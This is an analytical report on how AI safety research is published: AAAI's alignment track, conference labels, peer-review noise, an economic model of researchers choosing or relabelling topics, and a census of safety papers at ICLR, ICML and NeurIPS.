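AAAI (2026) increased the topics from eight to ten and the keywords from 12 to 22. It replaced the heading "Superintelligence" with "Recursive self-improvement and automated AI research". The chairs still ask how to control systems that may surpass human intelligence, but now also ask how to oversee AI systems that do research, including safety research, and how to recognise when that oversight is failing. This makes the topic easier to study, because researchers can run experiments on AI systems that do research but have no superintelligent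 system to test.

Other changes bring the track closer to current language models. The evaluation topic now includes what happens when a system recognises that someone is testing it. The chairs also added topics on how AI affects its users, including manipulation and emotional reliance, and on many AI systems acting together. The robustness topic has become narrower. In 2026 it covered systems that work well in new or hostile environments, and now it covers systems that keep their alignment or safety properties there. A paper on helping an image classifier cope with fog would have fit the 2026 description but doesn't clearly fit the new one.

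AAAI also added a fifth criterion, which credits a rigorous measurement, study, dataset, benchmark or tool that other researchers can build on. The student could now make a good case for a careful test set of false answers, even if her detection method were unremarkable.

The alignment track also moved to a later deadline than the main track. In 2024 it followed the main conference's timetable, with papers due on 15 August. For the 2027 conference, main-track papers were due on 28 July 2026 and alignment-track papers on 21 August, 24 days later. An author who missed the first deadline could still submit to the alignment track, and AAAI's call included instructions for withdrawing a main-track paper and resubmitting it there. In the extra 24 days, an author could run another experiment or rewrite the introduction around alignment.

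She couldn't wait for a rejection from the main track and then submit to the alignment track, however. The main track reviews papers in two phases and rejects some after the first, but AAAI had scheduled those rejections for 24 September, a month after the alignment deadline. The alignment track's own timetable doesn't include early rejections, so all its papers may reach the stage where authors answer their reviewers, which would be another reason to prefer the track. But AAAI says in its main call that all papers follow the same reviewing schedule, so this isn't certain.

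AAAI will announce decisions for both tracks on 30 November 2026. If the number of alignment papers rises again, the reason will be hard to identify because AAAI changed the topics, criteria and deadline in the same year.

### What the track has published

The alignment track grew by 61%, from 66 papers in its first year (counted from the table of contents in AAAI, 2025) to 106 in its second (counted from *40th AAAI 2026*, 2026, a listing in the computer-science bibliography dblp). The calls for both years had the same eight topics, four criteria and twelve keywords, so a broader definition of alignment doesn't explain the growth, unless reviewers became more generous.

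The alignment track grew faster than the main track between 2025 and 2026, but most of its increase would have happened if it had only kept pace with the conference. The first alignment volume is 586 pages long and starts on page 27,188 of the proceedings (AAAI, 2025). The second is 979 pages long and starts on page 37,204. If all the pages before these volumes belong to the main track, the main track grew by about 37%, and the alignment track's length rose from about 2.2% to 2.6% of the main track's.

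These shares are well below the 6.4% of accepted papers that Silva counted as safety across ten conferences in 2025. If AAAI resembles those conferences, most of its safety papers are still in the main track, so counting only the alignment track would miss them.

The calls and proceedings don't include the number of submissions to the track, so its acceptance rate can't be compared with the main track's. A rise from 66 to 106 papers could mean that many more people submitted alignment work, or that the chairs accepted a larger share of submissions. Only an increase in submissions would suggest that the track had encouraged people to write more alignment papers.

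Judging by their titles, the two largest groups of papers accepted in 2026 are about attacks on models (and defences against them) and methods for training models on human preferences. Fewer are about supervising or controlling advanced systems. One of these, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, treats confirmation bias as a challenge for scalable oversight. Dongyoon Hahm and colleagues studied how training a model to act as an agent can accidentally make it misaligned.

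Other papers seem to have little to do with the call for papers. The 2026 track includes a benchmark for Chinese essay writing, a measure of how realistic 3D shapes look, and a method for explaining melanoma diagnoses. The 2025 track included a study of classroom questions written with AI's help. These papers may be more relevant to alignment than is clear from their titles, but the reviewers applied the relevance criterion loosely, if at all.

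Authors also used the track's vocabulary more in the second year, when 40 of 106 titles (38%) contained some form of "align", up from 19 of 66 (29%). More of the work may have been about alignment, or authors may have learned which words the reviewers expected. The 40 include the paper about the measure of 3D shapes, because the measure's name contains "alignment".

The track seems open to newcomers. Only about a dozen of its 106 papers in 2026 have an author whose name also appears in the 2025 volume. Several of those teams continued the same line of work. For example, Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li published in both years on weak-to-strong generalisation, where a less capable model supervises a more capable one. The other papers' authors were new to the track, though they may have worked on the topic before.

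### A claim about status

In all three alignment calls, AAAI says it aims to present alignment problems as fundamental research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". Organisers can give alignment its own chairs and its own volume, but they can't decide what status the rest of the field gives the papers in it.

Researchers could test the claim by comparing alignment-track papers with main-track papers that had similar review scores, to see which got more citations or whose authors got better jobs. They could also ask hiring committees to rate CVs that were identical except for the track. Nobody seems to have published either comparison. It would also be useful to know whether safety researchers submit strong papers to the alignment track or the main track, since their choice shows which one they expect to help them more.

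ICLR's rule on who counts as a qualified reviewer lists AAAI without separating its tracks, which is mildly encouraging for authors in the alignment track. The missing acceptance rate is discouraging, because the Computing Research Association mentions acceptance rates when it explains the standing of conference papers to promotion committees, and a committee can't look up the alignment track's rate. AAAI could help these authors by publishing it, provided that it isn't much higher than the main track's.

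### Safety as a subject area

At the other three conferences, the only special treatment a safety paper might get comes from its label, and the labels differ. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists 21 topics, including machine learning for sustainability and for creative work, but not "safety" or "alignment". ICLR used the same label in 2026 and 2027, and ICML puts safety at the end of a long list.

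| Conference | Label in the call | What shares it with safety |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | No label for safety; the closest are "Socio-technical aspects of AI" and "Human interaction in AI systems" | Not applicable |
| ICLR 2026 and 2027 | "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" | Fairness, privacy |
| ICML 2026 | "trustworthy machine learning" | Reliability, causality, fairness, interpretability, privacy, robustness |

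The label in a call for papers isn't always the one that authors see when they submit. ICLR's 2026 submission records use "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations", but the call leaves out "alignment". One submission in this area is about training a model on data that stays spread across many devices. It shares a label with work on misaligned agents because both involve some kind of harm, although few people are experts in both.

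This affects who reviews a paper, because a broad label narrows the choice of reviewers less than a specific one. Under ICLR's label, the student's paper could go to someone who works on privacy and has never studied a language model's activations. If she files it under interpretation instead, the reviewers are more likely to understand her method but may care less about why it matters for safety. Reviewers at NeurIPS also bid for papers they want to review, so a clear title and abstract can attract an interested reviewer whatever the label.

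ICML's submission system has more specific subject areas than its call for papers. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists the 2026 accepted papers under 84 areas, including one for safety within "social aspects". Authors don't use the safety area consistently. Of four accepted papers on hallucinations, where a model produces false content, one is under safety, one is under robustness and two are under large language models. A paper on training models to satisfy conflicting objectives has "AI Safety" among its keywords but is under large language models, while one on detecting AI-generated images is under safety.

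Authors may choose a subject area as much for its reviewers as for how well it describes their work. A student whose method fits three areas could reasonably pick the one where she expects the most sympathetic reading. This freedom helps authors, but it makes the subject area a poor measure of how much safety research a conference publishes.

In 2026, NeurIPS varies its reviewing standards by type of contribution rather than by subject. Authors can mark a paper as, for example, theory, an early test of a risky idea, or a negative result, and reviewers get guidance on applying the criteria to that type. This could help some safety papers. The 2022 finding that a two-turn debate didn't help people answer hard questions could now be submitted as a negative result, although NeurIPS says it expects the bar for these to be high.

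### The argument over separate tracks

Supporters of a separate track can argue that its reviewers should be less likely than main-track reviewers to dismiss the problem or to miss that someone has already tried the same method. A critic could reply that reviewers who agree about the problem are too forgiving about the solution. The papers on essay writing and 3D shapes suggest that reviewers may already be too forgiving about relevance, though not necessarily about quality.

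A track also makes safety research visible. A student who has never heard of scalable oversight can find a volume of alignment papers in AAAI's proceedings, and she can see from AAAI's list of topics which problems experienced researchers think are worth working on. The subject areas at NeurIPS and ICLR give much less guidance. The list of topics is probably the track's best chance of changing what people study, since it can influence a project before it starts.

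The main worry about status is that people will see the alignment track as an easier way into the conference. The later deadline for 2027 could reinforce that impression, even if the reviewing is just as strict. Authors who share the worry will send their best safety papers to the main track, which will make the alignment track look weaker. They can do this because AAAI keeps the main track open to safety research, which also means they don't have to accept a less prestigious label.

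The other common objection is that a separate track isolates safety research. If safety papers have their own reviewers and their own volume, a researcher who works on faster training may never see them, and safety researchers would lose criticism from people who don't share their assumptions. But AAAI's track is part of a large conference, and its authors can attend the rest of it. A paper in the main track also isn't necessarily easier for outsiders to notice, since it is one of thousands.

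The best data on separation concern safety researchers and ethics researchers, whom conferences often put under the same label. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups.

Whether that number is high depends on the sizes of the groups. If the two were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, about half of all collaborations would stay within a group. If one group made up 90% of researchers, random choice would produce a figure of 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). The study's other results are stronger evidence of separation. Researchers in different groups were further apart in the network of co-authors, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between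 the groups. When Roytburg and Miller removed even a few of these papers or authors from the network, the separation increased sharply.

The study didn't examine tracks, so it can't show whether they cause isolation. Most of the period it covers came before AAAI's alignment track existed, so that track can't have caused most of the separation. Sharing a label at conferences such as ICLR evidently wasn't enough to bring the two groups together. The study also leaves out the relationship between safety researchers and people who work on making AI more capable, which matters most for topic switching, though researchers could measure it with the same method.

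*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four ways of dealing with the tensions between safety and ethics: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. A track for alignment alone seems closest to compartmentalised coexistence, whereas AAAI's 2024 track, which put fairness and safe control under the same chairs, looks more like an attempt at bridging. The tracks differ less in practice than in name, as the 2026 alignment track includes a paper on language models' bias against 93 stigmatised groups and several on whose values a model should follow.

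Safety researchers can also publish outside the general conferences. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) devotes its whole programme to security, privacy and related subjects, so its papers don't compete with a main track. FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops are separate events too, but they can be held close to a general conference. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) took place on the two days before NeurIPS, with organisers from OpenAI, Anthropic and universities. Kasirzadeh was one of them, so even a separate event can involve people who study how to connect the two fields. But researchers have to choose to attend such an event, while those at AAAI can come across an alignment paper by accident.

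## How a venue could change a researcher's choice of topic

A safety track or workshop draws someone into safety research only if moving there looks better to them than staying put. Economic models of science often reduce this kind of choice to a short formula:

expected reward = chance of acceptance × value of the publication − cost of doing the work

In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider how AI researchers choose between exploratory research and work designed to please reviewers. They point out that the work less likely to be accepted can still be the better choice if it takes little enough effort to produce. A researcher comparing topics therefore has to consider the effort each requires as well as its chance of acceptance, and a venue can influence either.

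| What a venue offers | Term it changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who know the subject | Chance | Higher for good papers, lower for papers that repeat old work |
| Status | Value | Higher if employers respect the venue, lower if they think it is an easy way in |
| Prizes | Value | Higher by the size of the prize times the chance of winning it |
| Early feedback | Chance at a later conference | Higher |
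| Contacts | Cost | Lower if a new co-author already knows the literature |
| Non-archival publication | Cost | Very low, because the same paper can still go to a main track |

A track can change a paper's odds of acceptance because it selects its papers separately. Every NeurIPS track does this, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

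Prizes tend to be small when averaged over the accepted papers. The 2022 NeurIPS workshop offered $100,000 in prizes and accepted 133 posters. That is about $750 per poster, hardly enough to make anyone spend a year on a new subject.

Workshops influence topic choice mostly because submitting to them takes little effort and carries little risk. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) quotes the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, which even lets authors submit a paper to the main track and a non-archival workshop at the same time. A workshop is therefore more likely to prompt a first small experiment than a change of field.

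### An invented example

Suppose a researcher works on faster training, and one published paper is worth 10 units to her career. Her usual papers have a 27% chance of acceptance, which was ICLR's rate in 2026, while a paper submitted to a safety track has a 30% chance. All the numbers here except the ICLR rate are invented, and those for effort count only what she does beyond the normal work of writing a paper.

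| Choice | Chance | Extra cost per paper | Expected reward per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with faster training | 27% | 0 | 2.7 |
| Learn the safety literature and write one safety paper | 30% | 1 | 2.0 |
| Learn it and write four safety papers | 30% | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Relabel a paper on faster training | 30% | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Relabel it when reviewers check for relevance | 25% | 0.1 | 2.4 |

If she plans only one safety paper, she is better off staying in her current field. She gains 0.3 from each safety paper and loses 1 by learning the field, so she needs four papers to come out ahead. In some areas of computing, students publish two or three papers in a whole PhD, and one who switched halfway through would graduate before making up the loss. Even after four papers, her net gain is 0.2, or one-fiftieth of a publication.

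The calculation also assumes that a paper four years from now is worth as much to her as one today. *From Helmut Jürgensen's Former Students* (2019), a model of computer scientists who switch topics or fields in pursuit of grants, allows for researchers who value later income less. If she values each paper at 80% of the one before, she needs five safety papers to break even. At 70%, she never breaks even, however many she writes. She has good reason to value later papers less, because the track might not last. AAAI changed the scope of its safety track twice in the first three years.

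Relabelling has none of these problems. It takes a new title and introduction, and the researcher benefits from the first paper. This makes it a better choice than either keeping the old topic or switching to a new one, unless reviewers check whether papers are relevant. Reviewers don't have to be very strict, because relabelling stops being worthwhile once a relabelled paper's chance of acceptance falls below 28%, two percentage points less than a genuine paper's.

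A track can also discourage relabelling by making submission more burdensome. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) describes how a journal could set its submission fee just high enough that researchers with weak papers expect to lose money and don't submit. AAAI's requirement that authors discuss earlier alignment research works a little like such a fee because the reading takes time, but it also burdens honest newcomers. A check on relevance, such as AAAI's first criterion, is better targeted, since it mainly hurts papers that have little to do with safety.

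### Rewarding what is easy to count

A funder or university that wanted more safety research might go further and reward people for the number of safety papers they publish. The classic argument against this comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which opens with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics said that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

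In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides her time between two equally tiring tasks, and her employer can measure only the first. If he pays her a bonus for it, she spends all her time on it, because the second task earns her nothing. If the job is worthless without the second task, he does better to pay a fixed wage. This works because people will do some work without a bonus, and they don't mind dividing it as the employer asks.

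Papers with "safety" in them are easier to measure than progress in making AI systems safer. A researcher who earned a bonus for each such paper would rather produce another quick benchmark than spend two years on a hard problem and possibly fail. Relabelling other work as safety research would be even more attractive, because it would raise the count in an afternoon. If a conference judged its safety track by the number of papers, the chairs would have a similar reason to accept marginal ones.

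This argument depends on the two tasks competing for time. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a stronger reward for the measurable task makes sense when work on one task makes the other easier. Publishing and making progress overlap, because writing a paper forces people to finish their experiments and lets others find mistakes. Counting safety papers would therefore do the most damage where the overlap is small, as with slow projects that produce one paper in three years.

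In the model, an employer can also encourage a task he can't measure by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. Similarly, a hiring committee that looked at a candidate's three best papers, instead of counting all of them, would penalize candidates less for taking on a slow safety project, without having to decide what counts as safety.

### Two committees judge the same papers

The example treats acceptance as a known probability, but a researcher might hope that her own paper is good enough to be accepted whoever reviews it. NeurIPS has twice tested how much acceptance depends on the choice of reviewers.

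In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the submissions and sent each to two independent committees. They split the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both halves had the necessary expertise. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They drew separate committees for each paper and didn't tell the reviewers that a second copy existed. In both years the conference generally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the results:

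| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Expected disagreement if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other didn't accept | 49% | 51% |

Different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Still, when two committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, both accepted 99 of them, about twice as many as random choices would have produced. A paper that one committee rejected had only a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

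Many of the disputed papers were close calls. The 2021 disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted small differences over borderline papers as agreement. Authors may also have raised the rate, because some of them answered only the more favourable set of reviews. But the 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and excluding those raises the rate to 27%.

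Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, half of the variation in the NeurIPS 2014 review scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. For accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between the scores and citations seven years later. For rejected papers they did find one, so the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

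Neither experiment covers the years in which AAAI has had an alignment track. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public ICLR review scores that two committees would have disagreed 20–25% of the time between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The true figure may be a little higher, since the same method gave 22% for the 2021 experiment, where the comparable result was 27%.

### What luck does to a small advantage

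An acceptance rate of 30% instead of 27% is worth 0.3 units on average, however noisy the reviewing is. But the researcher would have trouble noticing the difference in her own results. Over four papers, it adds about an eighth of an acceptance, while luck typically moves her total by almost one. By a standard statistical calculation, it would take about 3,500 submissions to each track to tell the two rates apart reliably. She would have to rely on published acceptance rates, and AAAI doesn't publish one for its alignment track.

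Authors also tend to overestimate their chance of acceptance. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked them to predict it in 2021, the median answer was about 70%, while the actual acceptance rate was about 26%. Someone who expects to get into the main track has little reason to look for a track with a higher acceptance rate. This makes it less likely that small differences in acceptance rates affect many people's choice of topic, and more likely that status or a sense of where the field is going does.

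Noise also makes it sensible to resubmit after a rejection, which further reduces the advantage. If she sends a paper to three main tracks in turn, with a 27% chance at each, it has a 61% chance of being accepted. Starting with the safety track instead raises that to 63%. The advantage is now worth 0.16 units, and she needs seven safety papers instead of four to make up for the effort of learning the field. This assumes that each attempt is independent and that delay does no harm. Resubmission is common, and more than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared at other good venues.

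The quality of her work matters far more than the track. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulates NeurIPS reviewing and reproduces the main results of both experiments. In the simulation, a paper that ranks between the top 3% and the top 10% of submissions is accepted 74% of the time, and one between the top 10% and the top 25% only 51%. If her first safety paper is weaker than her usual work by that much, her chance of acceptance falls by 23 percentage points, far more than the three she gains from the track. The invented learning cost of 1 may therefore be too low for an established researcher who is good at what she already does.

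Unreliable reviewing helps people with weak or barely relevant papers. In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) model authors who roughly know how good their paper is and submit it if the value of acceptance times its probability outweighs the burden of submitting. When reviews become less accurate, weaker papers have better odds and more authors submit them. The extra submissions overload the reviewers, whose judgements get worse, and this attracts still more submissions.

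Research on grants provides some evidence for the first half of this cycle. Adda and Ottaviani (2024), in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, studied the European Research Council and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a field's evaluation noise raised applications in that field by 0.4 standard deviations. They expect more noise in fields where researchers don't share a view of what good work looks like. Alignment is young and probably one of these fields, so its tracks may attract more submissions with little chance of acceptance than an equally selective track in an established subject.

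Reviewers could also disagree about which papers are relevant. In the 2021 experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. If reviewers agree as little about what is relevant to alignment, many relabelled papers will be judged relevant.

### What the model predicts

A small advantage should lead researchers to relabel their existing work before it leads any of them to change topic. In the example, relabelling is worthwhile once the advantage exceeds one point, but a single genuine safety paper is worthwhile only above ten points. If the number of safety papers jumped in a track's first year, and those papers used the same methods and datasets as their authors' earlier work, that would suggest relabelling. So would preprints that researchers posted before the call for papers and later retitled.

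Researchers who really switch to safety should do so more slowly than those who relabel existing work, and stay longer, because it takes several papers to make learning a new field worthwhile. Someone who only relabels can leave after one paper. Only about a dozen of the 106 papers in AAAI's 2026 alignment track had an author who had also published in the previous year's track, which looks more like brief participation than a lasting change of topic. But two years is a short time, and some of those who did not return may be publishing safety papers elsewhere. A proper test would follow these researchers across conferences for about five years.

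The effect of screening is easier to test if a conference cooperates. The conference could ask a random half of its reviewers to score relevance separately, then compare which papers each half rejected. It would have to release data on rejected submissions, because the proceedings don't show whose papers were screened out.

Screening may matter most in a track's first years. The model by Liu and colleagues has two stable outcomes. When most reviewers check papers carefully, exploratory research is rewarded and the workload stays manageable, but when most of them skim, work designed to please reviewers becomes dominant and adds to the load. The outcome depends partly on where a community starts. A safety track that recruits reviewers from among its authors could follow the same pattern, because researchers who got relabelled papers accepted early on may not object to more of them when they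 review. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so the model is a reason to watch for this problem, not evidence that it has happened.

Newcomers should move before established researchers. A first-year student has to learn some literature anyway, so she might give up only 0.2 units by choosing safety, and her first paper would more than make up for that. A professor with her own software, collaborators and reputation might give up 3 units and need more than ten papers to recover them. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) also assumes a fixed loss for entering a problem, but the loss is the same for everyone, which would rule out this prediction. A large laboratory could also move early, because it can spread the loss over many papers if its members share what they learn.

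The relevant measure would be how long authors had been publishing before their first safety paper. Every growing subject attracts students, so these authors should be compared with people who entered other new topics in the same year.

Researchers who do switch topics will probably start close to established research. *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021) presents an economic model of how researchers choose questions, in which a question close to existing knowledge offers a good chance of an answer for little effort. Robustness and interpretability have much larger literatures than scalable oversight, so a safety track is likely to attract work on those two topics. A conference that mainly wanted work on oversight would need to offer more than a slightly better chance of acceptance.

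### Other reasons for choosing a topic

These numbers all depend on measuring careers, learning and effort in the same units, which is difficult. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, raises this problem for economic accounts of which research is worth pursuing, and treats those accounts more as a framework for weighing considerations than as a way to calculate answers. The example should be read the same way, as showing that relabelling is easier than switching and not as a prediction of how many people will do either.

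It also leaves out curiosity and conviction. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) counts the intrinsic value scientists get from writing a proposal separately from what they gain by winning the grant. If the researcher working on faster training thought misalignment was important enough to be worth 1 unit to her, that would offset the effort of learning the field, and she would probably have switched without any track. A track with a small advantage changes the decision only for people whose other reasons are almost evenly balanced. If few people are in that position, even a well-designed track will have little effect.

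Many researchers don't choose their topics alone. A doctoral student usually works on something that her supervisor understands and has money for. She may be able to learn safety research easily, but nobody in an image-compression laboratory could advise her. The newcomers who take up safety because of a track are therefore more likely to be in groups that already do some safety research.

A grant may pay for salaries and computing for several years, which easily outweighs a three-point increase in the chance of acceptance at a track. Companies can assign people to a safety team, move them off it, or keep their results private, whatever a conference's acceptance rate. A respected track might still influence institutions, for example if its reputation led a department to hire alignment researchers. That could change what people study more than better odds of acceptance would, but it would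 take years and be hard to trace back to the track.

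## How many conference papers are about safety, and what they study

The main conference programmes contain more safety papers than they used to. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted nine in 2019, and ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 in 2026. An increase is what we would expect if safety venues had changed what many researchers work on, but a great deal else changed in those years, and the count depends on the definition of safety.

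### A census of three conferences

These figures come from a 2026 census of all 55,794 papers that the three conferences have accepted to their main programmes since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The census uses the narrow sense of safety, which covers misalignment and risks from the most advanced models.

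| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The last row is incomplete because NeurIPS doesn't meet until December 2026. The count of 999 will grow, but 8.3% is a reasonable estimate for the whole year because the three conferences have similar shares of safety papers.

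The growth of the conferences explains little of the increase in safety papers. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of accepted papers rose by about a third, while the number of safety papers almost quadrupled. If safety papers had kept their 1.5% share, the 2024 programmes would have included about 136 of them instead of 370.

The census describes the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects as fuzzy, and publishes the model's reasoning for each paper so that others can check it. The model labelled only nine of 2,701 papers as safety in 2019, so it wrongly gave that label to at most 0.3% of papers that year. At the same rate, about 40 of the 999 papers labelled as safety in 2026 would be mistakes. The real number is probably higher, because far more papers now deal with language models and fall near the boundary, but the error rate would have to rise about 25-fold to account for the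 whole increase.

Silva's count, which also relied on a language model and a narrow definition, gives 6.4% for 2025 across ten conferences, compared with 6.1% in the census. This agreement is reassuring, although the same misleading abstract could cause both models to misclassify a paper.

The census also applies a definition from 2026 to papers from 2019. The ICLR workshop on safe machine learning accepted 35 papers in 2019, almost four times as many as the census found in three entire conferences. Fourteen of them were on adversarial examples, and the census would probably class many such papers as reliability research. Attacks on image classifiers and chatbots can use similar mathematics, but only those on chatbots clearly involve an advanced model. Some of the growth may therefore come from researchers who kept doing the same kind of work while the systems they studied changed.

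Safety research seems to have once appeared more often in workshops than in main conference programmes. The 2022 NeurIPS workshop listed 133 posters, while the census found 48 safety papers in that year's three main programmes. Some of those posters may have become main-track papers a year or two later. If many did, the workshop helped authors finish or improve work that the census then counted, but nobody seems to have matched the posters with the later papers.

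### What the safety papers study

The census sorts the 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics. Six of them account for almost nine papers in ten.

| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training: training models to behave as people intend | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness: resisting inputs designed to fool a model | 298 | 13% |
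| Red-teaming: attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards: preventing harmful use or output | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising increasingly capable systems | 164 | 7% |
| The other eleven topics | 267 | 11% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring, and scheming (an AI system deceiving people to pursue its own goals) went from almost none to 142 combined.

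Interpretability and robustness together have almost six times as many safety papers as scalable oversight. This fits the prediction that newcomers will start close to established research, but the same pattern would appear if people already working on interpretability began to describe their research as safety.

Researchers also have reasons besides safety to work on the two largest topics. Even a company that isn't worried about misalignment wants its model to follow instructions, and a scientist may study a model's internal activations out of curiosity. So a paper can belong in the census even if its author would have written it without safety workshops.

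### Why other counts give different answers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on global research, uses a much broader definition. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, and annual output grew by 312%. These articles still made up only about 2% of all AI research.

ETO's share is lower than the census share despite its broad definition, partly because its data stop in 2023, when the census share was 1.5%, and partly because it compares safety articles with AI research in general, not only with papers at three selective conferences. ETO also relies on a trained classifier that sometimes labels other work as safety, and it asks readers to treat the numbers as estimates.

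At the other extreme, PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* assigns 953 of 5,410 posters, or 17.6%, to "safety / alignment / jailbreaks". Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A poster can belong to several categories, so a paper on faster image generation that mentions alignment could count under both safety and generative media.

The same blog post also has a stricter category. Of the 2,260 posters on language models and similar systems, 225 deal directly with safety, jailbreaks or red-teaming, which is 10% of those posters and 4.2% of the conference. Depending on the category, the same set of posters can put safety at 17.6% or 4.2% of ICLR, and the census figure lies between them.

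Much of the difficulty in counting safety papers comes from the word "alignment", which has other meanings. Research on *representational alignment*, the subject of an ICLR workshop, examines whether artificial and biological neural systems represent the world in similar ways, for example whether a vision model and a human brain group the same pictures together. According to ICLR, the workshop's organisers counted 688 submissions on the subject for the 2026 conference, up from 443 in 2025 and 303 in 2024. If ICLR accepted these papers at its overall rate of 27%, about 190 are in the proceedings. A search for "alignment" would pick up any that use the word, though most have nothing to do with misaligned AI.

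A language model that reads the whole abstract should usually recognise the difference, but some cases are hard. The 2026 workshop, for example, focused partly on using representational alignment to control neural systems and on the resulting behaviour. A paper about steering a model's behaviour through its internal representations could reasonably count as safety research.

The workshop's figures also show why raw counts can be misleading. Submissions on representational alignment rose by 55% in 2026, but ICLR's total submissions rose by 68%, so the subject's share fell from 3.8% to 3.5%. Safety's share of accepted papers rose over the same period, so the growth of the conferences can't explain that rise.

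### The jump between 2023 and 2024

The share of accepted papers about safety rose by 2.6 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, after rising by 1.2 points over the previous four years. Several possible causes came shortly before the larger increase.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | AAAI announces its track on safe and robust AI |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 9 December 2022 | NeurIPS hosts the safety workshop with $100,000 in prizes |
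| March and May 2023 | Open letters call for a pause in training the largest models and warn about extinction |
| About September 2023 to May 2024 | Authors submit papers for the 2024 conferences |
| August 2024 | Authors submit the first papers to AAAI's alignment track |

AAAI's alignment track could not have influenced the papers at the three 2024 conferences, because it received its first papers after authors had submitted to all three. AAAI's earlier track came in time to influence them, but most of its topics would probably fall under reliability in the census.

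The dates don't show how much each of the other possible causes contributed to the jump. ChatGPT came out nine days before the NeurIPS workshop, so anyone who began a safety project in early 2023 could have been responding to either. New funding arrived at about the same time, including more than $900,000 for safety competitions, separate from the workshop's own prizes. The yearly totals would be the same if ChatGPT caused the whole jump or if it caused half and the workshop and the prizes caused the rest.

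The three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, although they label the subject differently and NeurIPS has no label for it. If labels strongly influenced what people submitted, the shares would probably differ more. A cause that affected the whole field is a simpler explanation, but a workshop at one conference could also influence papers at the others, because many researchers submit to all three.

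The spread of language models may have increased the number of safety papers without making researchers more interested in safety. In PIRA Blog's count, 41.8% of ICLR's 2026 posters deal with language models or similar systems, and a tenth of those are directly about safety. If that fraction had stayed the same while these systems grew from a minor subject to two-fifths of the conference, safety papers about them would have risen from almost none to 4.2% of all papers. That is half the share in the census, although the two counts use different methods.

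ETO's broader count also had an especially big jump, but a year earlier, in 2023. The definitions differ too much for a firm conclusion, but a delay would make sense because papers take months to get from submission to a conference. If research increased during 2023, the cause must have acted quickly, which fits the release of ChatGPT better than a slow improvement in the status of safety venues.

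Interest in safety among conference attendees was also ahead of the number of papers. According to ICLR's *ML Safety Social*, organisers of informal safety meet-ups reported more than 200 people at once at NeurIPS in 2023 and more than 150 at ICML. The census found 101 safety papers across all three main programmes that year. Many attendees were probably curious rather than committed, but the conferences evidently had potential newcomers before the 2024 jump in papers. The meet-ups are also a kind of venue, so they could have contributed to the growth as well as reflecting interest.

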